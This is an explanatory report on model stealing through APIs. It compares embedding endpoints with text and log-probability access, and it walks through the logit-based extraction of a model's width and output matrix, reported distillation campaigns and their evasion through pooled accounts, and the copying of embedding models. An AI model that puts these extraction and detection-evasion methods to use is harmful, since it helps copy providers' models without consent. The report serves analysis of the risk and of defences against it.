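# Do embedding endpoints add model-theft risk beyond other API access?

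## What does an embedding endpoint return, and what counts as model theft?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model returns to represent a text. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together, so software can compare meanings by calculating the distance between their vectors. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, lists search, clustering, recommendation and classification among the common uses.

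Several AI companies sell embeddings through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers and receive answers. The embedding endpoint is the part of the API that accepts a text and returns its embedding vector. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, stay with the provider.

Providers often keep more than the weights secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture and training method. They say providers usually keep such details secret for competitive reasons and for safety, since attackers do better against a model they know more about. But every answer from an API carries some information about the model that computed it, so an outsider who collects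 enough answers may be able to copy the model or work out its hidden details, which researchers call model stealing.

An embedding endpoint returns thousands of precise numbers for each text, while a chatbot returns only words. Whether this extra detail makes a model easier to steal depends on which model produced the numbers and what the thief wants.

### From a sentence to a vector

OpenAI's guide uses the sample text "Your text string goes here". Software called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, the words or fragments of words that language models operate on. The token count in OpenAI's sample response is five. A model that generates text then looks up each token in its input embedding table, which stores one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, so the five tokens become five vectors.

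These vectors then pass through a transformer, the standard architecture of current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and its length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. In a model that generates text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state for "string" draws on "Your text" but not on "goes here". This is because the model has to predict what comes next without seeing it.

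After the last layer, the output projection matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token that could follow. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation in a line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the final hidden state of h numbers, and W is the output projection matrix, with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, with 32,000 tokens for LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A customer who receives only the finished text doesn't see the hidden state or the logits.

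An embedding model takes the same route as far as the last layer and then leaves it. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe the steps for the model that Google currently sells. They start from the weights of Gemini, Google's generating model, and let information flow in both directions, so that the hidden state for "string" now reflects "goes here" as well. A text of L tokens yields L final hidden states. The model averages them, number by number, into a single vector (the usual name for this step is mean pooling), and a linear projection, which is one more learned matrix, brings that average to the length on sale:

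E = f((t₁ + t₂ + … + t_L) / L)

where t₁ to t_L are the final hidden states, f is the projection and E is the embedding, with 3,072 numbers. There are no logits and there is no next token.

Finally, the endpoint divides every number in the vector by the vector's overall length, which leaves a vector of length 1. OpenAI does this too. Customers mostly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions.

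Each of these steps removes something an attacker might want. Averaging merges the hidden states for up to 8,192 tokens, Google's input limit, into one vector, and nobody can recover the separate states from the average alone. The projection mixes the numbers using a matrix the customer never sees. Scaling to length 1 discards the vector's original magnitude. The returned vector still closely reflects the model's computation, but it is not a direct readout of the model's internals.

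Customers can also ask for shorter vectors. Google and OpenAI both train their models with Matryoshka representation learning. In Google's version, the training procedure scores the first 768 numbers as a complete embedding, then the first 1,536, and so on, so that the first part of the vector works without the rest. Google's developer guide, *Embeddings*, reports that its older model, gemini-embedding-001, scores 68.16 on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings, with 2,048 numbers, 67.99 with 768 and 63.31 with 128. OpenAI reports that its large model, cut from 3,072 numbers to 256, still beats its previous-generation model at 1,536. The first few hundred numbers therefore contain most of what is useful to a customer and much of what a copyist would want to imitate.

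Training matters more to the theft question than any of these output steps, because it makes the embedding model different from its parent. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the older Google model was trained, starting from Gemini. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that answers it, and the training objective favors a higher cosine similarity between the query's vector and that passage's vector than between the query's vector and those of other passages in the same batch. The first stage uses a very large collection of web titles and passages and is meant to adapt the weights "from autoregressive generation to encoding", that is, from writing text to representing it. The second stage uses smaller, task-specific datasets. The team then averages the weights from several training runs to produce the final model.

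It is hard to say how large the difference is. Shanbhogue and colleagues use much the same recipe, but they don't report the size or version of the Gemini model they started with, or how far training moved its weights.

Google has disclosed more about the small embedding models it builds from Gemma, its open model family. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes an embedding model made from a Gemma 3 model with 300 million parameters. It has 24 layers and a width, or hidden dimension, of 768. After pooling, one projection expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and another reduces it to 768. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a successor that uses a single projection. The length of the returned vector is thus a design choice separate from the transformer's width, so a reader who sees "3,072" in a product listing can't infer the model's width from it.

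### Three meanings of "embedding"

The word "embedding" has three meanings here. The input embedding table is part of the model's weights, and it gives a token the same vector whatever text surrounds it. Researchers also call a hidden state an embedding. Shanbhogue and colleagues, for example, use "token embeddings" for the final hidden states, one per token, which exist only while the model is computing. Third, an embedding endpoint returns one vector per text, made by pooling and projecting the hidden states of a model that the provider has usually retrained for the purpose. Below, "embedding" without qualification means the vector that the endpoint returns.

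The overlap causes confusion in the literature on model theft. In the best-known attack on commercial language models, Carlini and colleagues recover what they call the "embedding projection layer". This layer is W in the formula above, the output projection matrix of a generating model. They recover it from logits and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities), without using an embedding endpoint. Their "embedding dimension" is the width of the generating model, whereas in Google's papers the "output embedding dimension" is the length of the vector that the endpoint returns.

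The product names are also easy to confuse. One of the models in that attack was OpenAI's ada, which generates text, and OpenAI also sells an embedding model called text-embedding-ada-002. A reader who has heard that researchers stole ada's embedding layer could easily conclude that they did it by buying embeddings.

### What the providers sell in late 2026

OpenAI and Google together list five text embedding models. The OpenAI prices below come from its model pages for *text-embedding-3-large* and *text-embedding-ada-002*, and the Google prices come from the price list Google had online in May 2026.

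| Model | Accepts | Default vector length | Price per million text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | text | 3,072 | $0.13 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | text | 1,536 | $0.02 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | text | 1,536 | $0.10 |
| Google gemini-embedding-2 | text, images, audio, video, PDF | 3,072 | $0.20 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | text | 3,072 | $0.15 |

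Customers can choose any embedding length from 128 to 3,072 dimensions for gemini-embedding-2, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model*. Google offers a free tier for both of its models.

At these low prices, embedding a million passages of 200 tokens each (200 million tokens in total) costs $26 with OpenAI's large model and $4 with the small one. The $26 buys about three billion numbers.

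Other companies also sell embedding models. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, offers *Embed 5* in a Pro and a Fast version. Microsoft entered the market in November 2026 with a model for text and images. According to Modi (2026), in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, the model finds answers in charts, tables and scanned pages. Amazon and Voyage sell competing models, which Google's researchers compared with their own.

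Commercial embedding models change slowly by the standards of the industry. OpenAI still describes text-embedding-3-large as its most capable embedding model, although its knowledge cutoff is September 2021. When OpenAI launched this generation, it kept the previous model, text-embedding-ada-002, on sale, as it explained in *new embedding models and api updates*, and it still offers that model today. This slow pace gives an attacker plenty of time to copy a model and keeps the copy useful for longer.

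Providers vary considerably in what they disclose about the models behind these vectors. Google publishes the pooling method, the projection, the training objective and the fact that the weights started out as Gemini's. The research papers make clear that the vectors do not come directly from the chatbot, although Google's launch post, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), describes the model as "based on Gemini", which could suggest that they do.

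OpenAI discloses less. It names the tokeniser, vector lengths, input limit and benchmark scores, but its guide does not describe the model's architecture, size or relation, if any, to the GPT models. According to Lee and colleagues, Neelakantan and colleagues built embedding models in 2022 by retraining OpenAI's GPT-3 on a contrastive objective. The largest had 175 billion parameters. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's current embedding models were also built from GPT models.

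Outsiders have to guess at the architecture, as Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) do in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, using documentation and published software. Cohere's earlier embed-english-v3.0 had a public tokeniser of the type used by BERT, an open language model that Google released in 2018. It accepted at most 512 tokens and returned 1,024 numbers, so they suspect it is a variant of BERT large. They could say only that OpenAI's large model is probably not BERT, because it accepts longer inputs and returns longer vectors, and that it might derive from a text-generating model or from the encoder of T5, another open model. An attacker can therefore find some architectural clues before paying for any embeddings.

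### What counts as theft

People use "model theft" for outcomes that differ greatly in what the thief gets. In the most complete form, the thief gets the model itself by copying its weight files, either by breaking into the provider's systems or with an insider's help. An embedding endpoint doesn't affect this risk, because copying the files doesn't require querying the model.

Exact extraction aims at the same prize from outside. The attacker recovers the model's actual parameters, or parameters equivalent to them, by calculation from its answers. The qualification about equivalence is necessary because different parameters can produce identical answers. Suppose the attacker sees only the product W · g(p). Multiply W by some invertible matrix G, multiply g(p) by the inverse of G, and the product does not change:

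(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

The attacker cannot determine which of the two versions the provider uses, no matter how many such answers they collect. Carlini and colleagues therefore claim recovery "up to symmetries", which for practical purposes is as good as the original. Recovering a single matrix from a large model also counts as exact extraction, although the thief could not run the model with that matrix alone.

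Functional copying reproduces a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. The copyist sends the target many inputs, collects the outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. Engineers call this distillation and routinely use it on models they own. *EmbeddingGemma 2*, for example, learned partly from the vectors of a larger teacher model. Here, distillation counts as theft when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. The dispute is over training a model on the vectors, since holding them is no offence. OpenAI tells customers that they own the embeddings they buy and may share them online.

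A functional copy of a model can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity, and the two standards can give different results for the same copy. Carlini and colleagues, following Jagielski and colleagues, define accuracy as matching the target's performance on some particular kind of data, and fidelity as giving approximately the same output as the target on every valid input. A copy of a generative model that solves as many programming problems as the original but makes different mistakes would be accurate on those problems but not faithful. A faithful copy would assign nearly the same probability to every possible next token after any prompt, so it would also reproduce the original's mistakes.

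The difference between accuracy and fidelity matters in practice when a company has already paid to embed, say, ten million documents with a commercial model. An accurate copy finds the right documents as often as the original does, provided that it embeds both the documents and the queries. A high-fidelity copy places new queries in the original's vector space, so it can embed the queries alone and search the vectors the company has already bought. Tamber and colleagues test their copies both ways, and using the copy for queries and the API for documents is the closer check on fidelity. Nobody can test every possible text, so any claim of fidelity depends on which texts were tested.

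In the last and much less serious outcome, the attacker learns an architectural fact that the provider has not disclosed, such as the hidden dimension, the number of layers or the total number of parameters. This alone does not copy any of the model, but it can still be useful. A transformer's width often tracks its total size, so a competitor who knows the width can estimate the size of the provider's model. An attacker who knows the width also has one fewer unknown in the next attack.

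Achieving one of these outcomes does not necessarily make the others easier. Someone could build a working copy of a company's embedding model without knowing how many layers the original has, or learn the exact width of a generative model without getting any closer to having a copy of it. The claim that embeddings "increase the risk of model theft" is therefore vague unless it specifies which outcome is meant.

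### Marginal risk, and the two targets

Measuring the added risk also requires a comparison, because an embedding endpoint is rarely an attacker's only option. The same customer can usually buy text from the provider's generating models, sometimes with log-probabilities, and can download open models for free. The useful measure is marginal risk, which is the extra copying that one kind of access makes possible, given the access the attacker already has and the same budget. If $1,000 split between text and embeddings yields no better a copy than $1,000 spent on text alone, the endpoint adds no marginal risk for that attacker and that target, however much information its vectors contain. The budget has to stay fixed because more money buys more answers of any kind, so adding embeddings on top of the original spending would mix their effect with that of the extra money.

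The risk that an embedding endpoint adds can depend on what else the attacker has access to. A vector that would help an attacker who sees only text may add nothing for one who already has log-probabilities.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an essay on how developers can let outsiders study a model without handing it over, Shevlane asks how much of a model's internal functioning a developer can expose before an attacker can steal the model. He counts embeddings, which OpenAI had by then added to GPT-3, as deeper access to that model. This description is reasonable if the vectors are GPT-3's own hidden states, or something close to them, but it fits much less well if they come from a separate model initialized from GPT-3. Most of the disagreement about embeddings and theft comes from the difference between these two cases.

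In one case, the target is the embedding model itself. The model outputs only vectors, so a copyist can get its full output for any text they send to the endpoint. Withdrawing the endpoint would remove most of the copyist's material, but perhaps not all of it. Google, for example, also sells a managed search tool that embeds a customer's documents and passes the retrieved passages to a generating model. Someone with access only to such a tool would have to learn from which passages it picked. The marginal risk of selling vectors is therefore how much more they help a copyist than those search results would. The product at risk sells for between $0.02 and $0.20 per million tokens.

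In the other case, the target is the generating model, which is usually more valuable and is the one most people worry about being stolen. The vectors matter only if they reveal information about that model that can't be obtained more easily from its text and log-probabilities. They plausibly would if the endpoint returned the generating model's own hidden states. With a retrained model such as Gemini Embedding 2, it depends on how much of the parent model remains after retraining, pooling and projection. If a provider doesn't disclose what its embedding model was built from, as OpenAI doesn't in its guide, an outsider can't tell which of these two situations applies.

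## How much of a model can be copied without embeddings?

An attacker who buys only text output can train a model that does many of the same tasks as the original. Until early 2024, an attacker who could also get log-probabilities could calculate the original's width and its last weight matrix. An embedding endpoint adds risk only if it lets an attacker copy more than these methods do, or copy the same amount more cheaply.

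### Training on a model's answers

An attacker who copies a model from its text output usually starts with an open model, because training a large model from scratch is expensive. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker then fine-tunes the open model on prompts paired with the target's answers. Engineers call the target the teacher and the copy the student.

Fine-tuning works token by token. The training software gives the student the prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, then checks how probable the student makes the token that the teacher wrote next. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

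L = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student assigns to that token. The loss falls as the student assigns higher probabilities to the teacher's tokens. The formula doesn't depend on the teacher's architecture, so the student can have a different width and number of layers.

A copyist can learn more from each query if the API returns log-probabilities as well as text. The original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 and called "knowledge distillation", trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60% and "nurse" 30% at some point in a sentence. A student that sees those probabilities can learn both from one query. A student that sees only text gets the single word "doctor", and the copyist would have to repeat the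 prompt many times to estimate the probabilities.

Someone copying a model without embeddings can make up for their absence by collecting large amounts of its text, which now includes working code and long worked solutions. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that developers now often use distillation simply to produce training data. They mix the copied model's answers into a larger training programme of their own.

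Pang and colleagues also review how attackers first trained their copies on labels from classification services, then on embeddings, which are richer than labels, and now mainly on text. They argue that text carries linguistic patterns and dependencies between words that make complex behaviour easier to learn. They did not run an experiment comparing the three kinds of output on the same budget, but their argument suggests that someone copying a text-generating model would rather have its text than its embeddings.

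Google uses distillation to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face used it to make a version of BERT that was 40% smaller and kept 97% of the performance. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026), OpenAI was still encouraging customers to distil its leading models through its API in October 2024.

### What the companies reported in 2025 and 2026

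Three months later, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models without permission. Detailed figures came a year after that, in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax.

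A larger case followed within months. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026, for Reuters) describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. A provider that looked at each account separately could easily miss such a campaign.

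The laboratories sought training data beyond Claude's final answers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already completed. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide scores for reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

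OpenAI described a similar shift in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the company as saying that Chinese developers had progressed from extracting chains of reasoning to multi-stage pipelines that generate synthetic data, clean it and then train the student model on preferences between answers.

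Attempts to copy models also come from outside China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes attempts to copy Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign sent over 100,000 prompts, some of which instructed Gemini to reason in the same language as the user. Google's analysts concluded that the campaign was meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google also reports that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

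In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation so far. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry denied this and said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

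All of these figures come from the providers whose models' answers were taken or from their government, and the providers decided which traffic to count as distillation. Anthropic does give reasons for its attributions. It matched network addresses and payment methods, traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and found that request metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

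### How providers respond

Because the individual requests look ordinary, detection depends on patterns across accounts. Anthropic looks for many accounts that send variations of one prompt aimed at the same narrow skill. The US agencies suggest watching for signs such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also advise providers to vary their answers to suspected copiers, or to route them to a weaker model without telling them. Google says that some of its defences can make the student model perform worse.

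These measures have not stopped the copying. Copyists reach the models through resellers that run large pools of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's letter to Congress suggests the company's own efforts have not eliminated the problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), some copyists avoid the provider by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Checks on the copyist's own account cannot prevent this. An ordinary chat log contains text but no log-probabilities or embeddings, so this route favours copying from text.

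A provider can also try to detect copies. Pang and colleagues instruct the model to use distinctive words in its answers, and the provider then checks whether a suspect model uses them unusually often. In experiments with ChatGPT as the target, they could detect copies trained on as few as 400 queries. This may help the provider in a dispute, but only after the model has been copied.

### What the copies gain and lack

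It is much harder to say how much the copying achieved. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the answers but doesn't measure how much the answers improved their models.

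NSA, CISA and FBI must also be wrong about either which models DeepSeek distilled or when. They list GPT-5 among the models it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 appeared early that year.

Toner reached a more cautious conclusion in April 2026. She considers the evidence of copying strong and thinks it gives Chinese developers some benefit, but she says public information does not show how much. She doubts that copying is the main reason they keep up with American companies, pointing to their own research talent and other ways of acquiring secrets.

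The volumes partly support her view. Developers train frontier models on trillions of words, so a few billion tokens of copied answers are roughly a thousandth of the total. But developers use much smaller datasets in the last stages of training, when they teach a model to reason and use tools. A few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal there. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

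Toner told the senators that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale", because it supplies only one ingredient of a training programme. A distiller still needs a capable base model, chips and engineers, and ends up with a different model. Someone who steals the weight file gets all of the original model's capabilities at once and can modify them.

The copy is also likely to be uneven, because the student is trained to match the teacher only on the prompts that the copyist sent. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges about coding and tools might produce a student that is accurate on those tasks, but they give no reason to expect it to match the teacher on medical questions or poetry.

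Customers with text access also don't see most of the teacher's reasoning. Google usually gives them a summary of what Gemini wrote while working towards an answer, and Techzine reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also no longer show the reasoning in full. This is why so many of the campaigns tried to get the models to write it out. Reasoning written on request may be useful for training, but it doesn't necessarily match the reasoning that led to the original answer.

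Anthropic adds that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help develop biological weapons. This is plausible, since someone who collects millions of coding answers to train a copy will collect few refusals. But Anthropic reports no test of a copied model. Toner's account of what distillation can't do is also based on expert judgement rather than an experiment.

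### What log-probabilities revealed

In early 2024 two research groups showed that log-probabilities could reveal exact facts about the original model, which is not a goal of copying a model from its text. Both groups exploited the fact that a model's hidden state is much smaller than the set of logits computed from it. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, computes 32,000 logits from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

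Each logit vector is W · g(p), the output projection matrix multiplied by the final hidden state, so it is a sum of W's columns weighted by the entries of the hidden state. In a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, each logit vector has five numbers but is a weighted sum of the same two columns. Once a researcher has two independent logit vectors, every later one is a weighted sum of those two. All the vectors therefore lie on a plane in five-dimensional space, and the plane's dimension equals the model's width.

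For a real model, Carlini and colleagues collect the logit vectors for n random prompts and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q:

Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q, meaning the number of its columns that are independent of one another, can't exceed the hidden dimension h. It equals h in practice once n is larger than h, because W and H almost always use all the dimensions available to them.

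Computers round numbers, so no column of Q is ever an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into three:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how much the answers vary along each one. The values are large for directions the model uses and tiny for those that come only from rounding. The model's width is the position where the values drop most sharply. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width is 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048.

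The same calculation nearly gives the matrix itself. The directions in U with large singular values span the same subspace as W's columns, so each set can be written as mixtures of the other:

U · Σ = W · G

for some invertible matrix G with h rows and h columns, keeping only the h directions with large singular values. The attacker knows the left side but not G, which is the ambiguity described earlier. For the smallest LLaMA model, G has about 17 million entries and W has 131 million. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't remove the ambiguity completely in a transformer of the usual design. An attacker who also knew the hidden states could solve for W directly.

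They first tested the method on six open models, whose widths they could check. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method estimated 757 instead of 768, but inspection showed that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The researchers scored the recovered matrices by choosing the G that gave the best match and measuring the remaining root-mean-square error, which ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006. A randomly initialised matrix had an error of 0.02, more than 30 times the largest of these.

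Commercial APIs didn't return complete logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias option let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could combine these two features to assemble a full vector from many partial responses. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

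| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the matrices for ada and babbage for less than $20 in total, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. They did not extract the other three matrices because they wanted to protect the models, and they did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models because OpenAI asked them not to. The often-repeated figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version, and the estimate for the chat version was four times as high.

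Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish their measurement. They worked directly with probabilities, which keep the low-dimensional structure of the logits because the softmax function removes only a constant added to every logit. They collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of next-token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

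They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make the width look larger than it is. About 500 corrupted answers would explain the gap. From the width they inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of that width. OpenAI confirmed Carlini's figure privately but never published it, so outsiders still can't check this guess.

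Finlayson and colleagues also showed that the subspace identifies the model. A complete answer from one saved version of a small Pythia model fitted that version's subspace, but not the subspaces of the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could use this to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model. If the answers change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

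They concluded that such uses outweigh the harm. They argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor recover all the parameters of the output matrix or improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues do recover the matrix, up to G, but they also see no immediate practical consequences. The results may still help a copyist indirectly. Once the subspace is known, collecting a complete set of probabilities takes far fewer queries, about 800 instead of 20,000 in one of Finlayson's estimates for an API of that period. The original form of distillation used complete probabilities.

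### How the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers describe the changes only as similar to the defences they had proposed.

One of those proposals is to forbid customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which by their estimate would make the attack ten times as expensive. Another is to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but also take away a tool that customers use to control a model's output. A third is to disguise the width by adding extra dimensions to the last layer and filling them with faint random noise. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

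Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI had chosen to deter the attack by making it expensive. They point out that removing log-probabilities is not a complete defence in theory, but makes the attack extremely slow. They considered removing logit bias more effective because they knew of no way to recover complete probabilities without it. None of these measures affects embedding endpoints.

Some commercial services still offer log-probabilities. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of commercial model services, describes them as an optional output alongside text. This describes the industry in general, and the options can differ between models from the same company, so a fair estimate of marginal risk has to start from the documentation of the particular generating model. Even if a model offers log-probabilities, the 2024 attack may not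 work on it, because that attack also needed logit bias.

### Why the rest of the model stays out of reach

The output projection matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, which is about 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B it has 32,000 × 8,192, or 262 million, which is about 0.4%. The matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, while most of the matrices inside the model grow with the square of the width, and larger models usually have more layers. The attack therefore recovers a smaller share of larger, more valuable models.

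Researchers have extracted complete neural networks through queries, but those networks were tiny. Carlini and colleagues give three layers and 100 neurons as a typical size. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network's output consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker who changes the input by very small amounts can locate the bends and use them to calculate each unit's weights.

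Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why this method fails on commercial language models. The method requires very small changes to the input, but the input consists of tokens, and an attacker can't enter something between "cat" and "dog". It also looks for the sharp bends in ReLU functions, while language models mostly use smoother functions. Language models contain parts that existing methods can't handle, such as attention, which passes information between tokens, and normalisation, which rescales the hidden states. They are also several orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have extracted this way. Finally, the calculations need great precision, but the APIs return rounded numbers.

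The attack on the last layer avoids these problems because that layer is linear and its output is close to what the API returns. The layer before it is not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue inwards. They did suggest a possible refinement based on the fact that providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits. In principle, only one choice of G would then produce a matrix made entirely of permitted values. Mathematicians believe that finding it is intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

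Researchers have made less progress since then than it can seem. Zhou and colleagues, whose literature search ran to June 2026, write in their introduction that attackers can steal proprietary weights through an API. But Carlini and colleagues took only a single matrix from each of the OpenAI models they attacked. In testimony two years after that attack, Toner still treated access to the weight file as the way to steal a model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation already does.

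## How closely can an embedding model be copied from its own vectors?

An embedding endpoint returns the model's complete output, so copying the model is simpler than copying a chatbot from its text. In their main experiment on commercial products, Tamber and colleagues copied the best embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere then sold, at an estimated cost of under $300 each. The copies scored about 89% as high as the originals on subjects outside the copies' training data. But a free model no larger than the copies scored about as high as the originals on a similar benchmark, which limits the value of a copy.

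### How the copying works

Copying an embedding model is a form of distillation that uses vectors instead of written answers. The attacker pays the API to embed many texts, then trains an open model on the resulting text-vector pairs.

The student's own vectors usually have the wrong length. BERT base, for example, has a width of 768, while OpenAI's large model returns 3,072 numbers. Tamber and colleagues average the student's final hidden states and multiply the average by one more learned matrix:

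s = A · m

Here m is the average, which has 768 numbers, and A is a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns. The student's vector, s, now has 3,072 numbers, the same as the API's. Training adjusts A together with the rest of the student.

The loss is the average cosine distance between the two sets of vectors:

L = 1 − (1/n) Σ cos(tᵢ, sᵢ)

where tᵢ is the API's vector for text i, sᵢ is the student's vector for the same text, and n is the number of texts. Suppose the API returns (0.6, 0.8) and the student returns (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so this text adds 0.04 to the average, and the software changes the student's weights to turn its vector slightly towards the API's. Both sets of vectors have length 1, so a student that gets the direction right also gets every number right.

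Every text thus gives the student up to 3,072 exact target values, while a chatbot's reply gives it only one word at each position.

### From image encoders to sentence encoders

Researchers first tried this on image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to copy an encoder with as few queries as possible. They trained the copy to return the target's vector for each image and for altered versions of it, such as a mirrored or greyscale one. Developers train these encoders to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same vector, so the vector from one query can be reused for many altered versions. In one test, a copy made with 2,500 queries was as good as one made with 252,500, for which the researchers had queried the target separately with every altered image.

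They judged each copy by training small classifiers on its vectors, for tasks such as recognising traffic signs, and comparing their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the original's vectors. They copied CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, using 113,000 images. They also copied an encoder that the company Clarifai sold through an API, using 5,000 queries that cost $16. The copies reached at least 93% of the originals' accuracy on every task. The researchers did not need to know the architecture of Clarifai's encoder, which the company had not disclosed.

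Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, changed the loss to a contrastive one, which pulls the copy's vector for an image towards the target's vector for that image and away from the vectors for other images. In one test, where the copyist's images came from a different collection than the target's training images, this raised the copy's accuracy from 45.7% to 71.4%.

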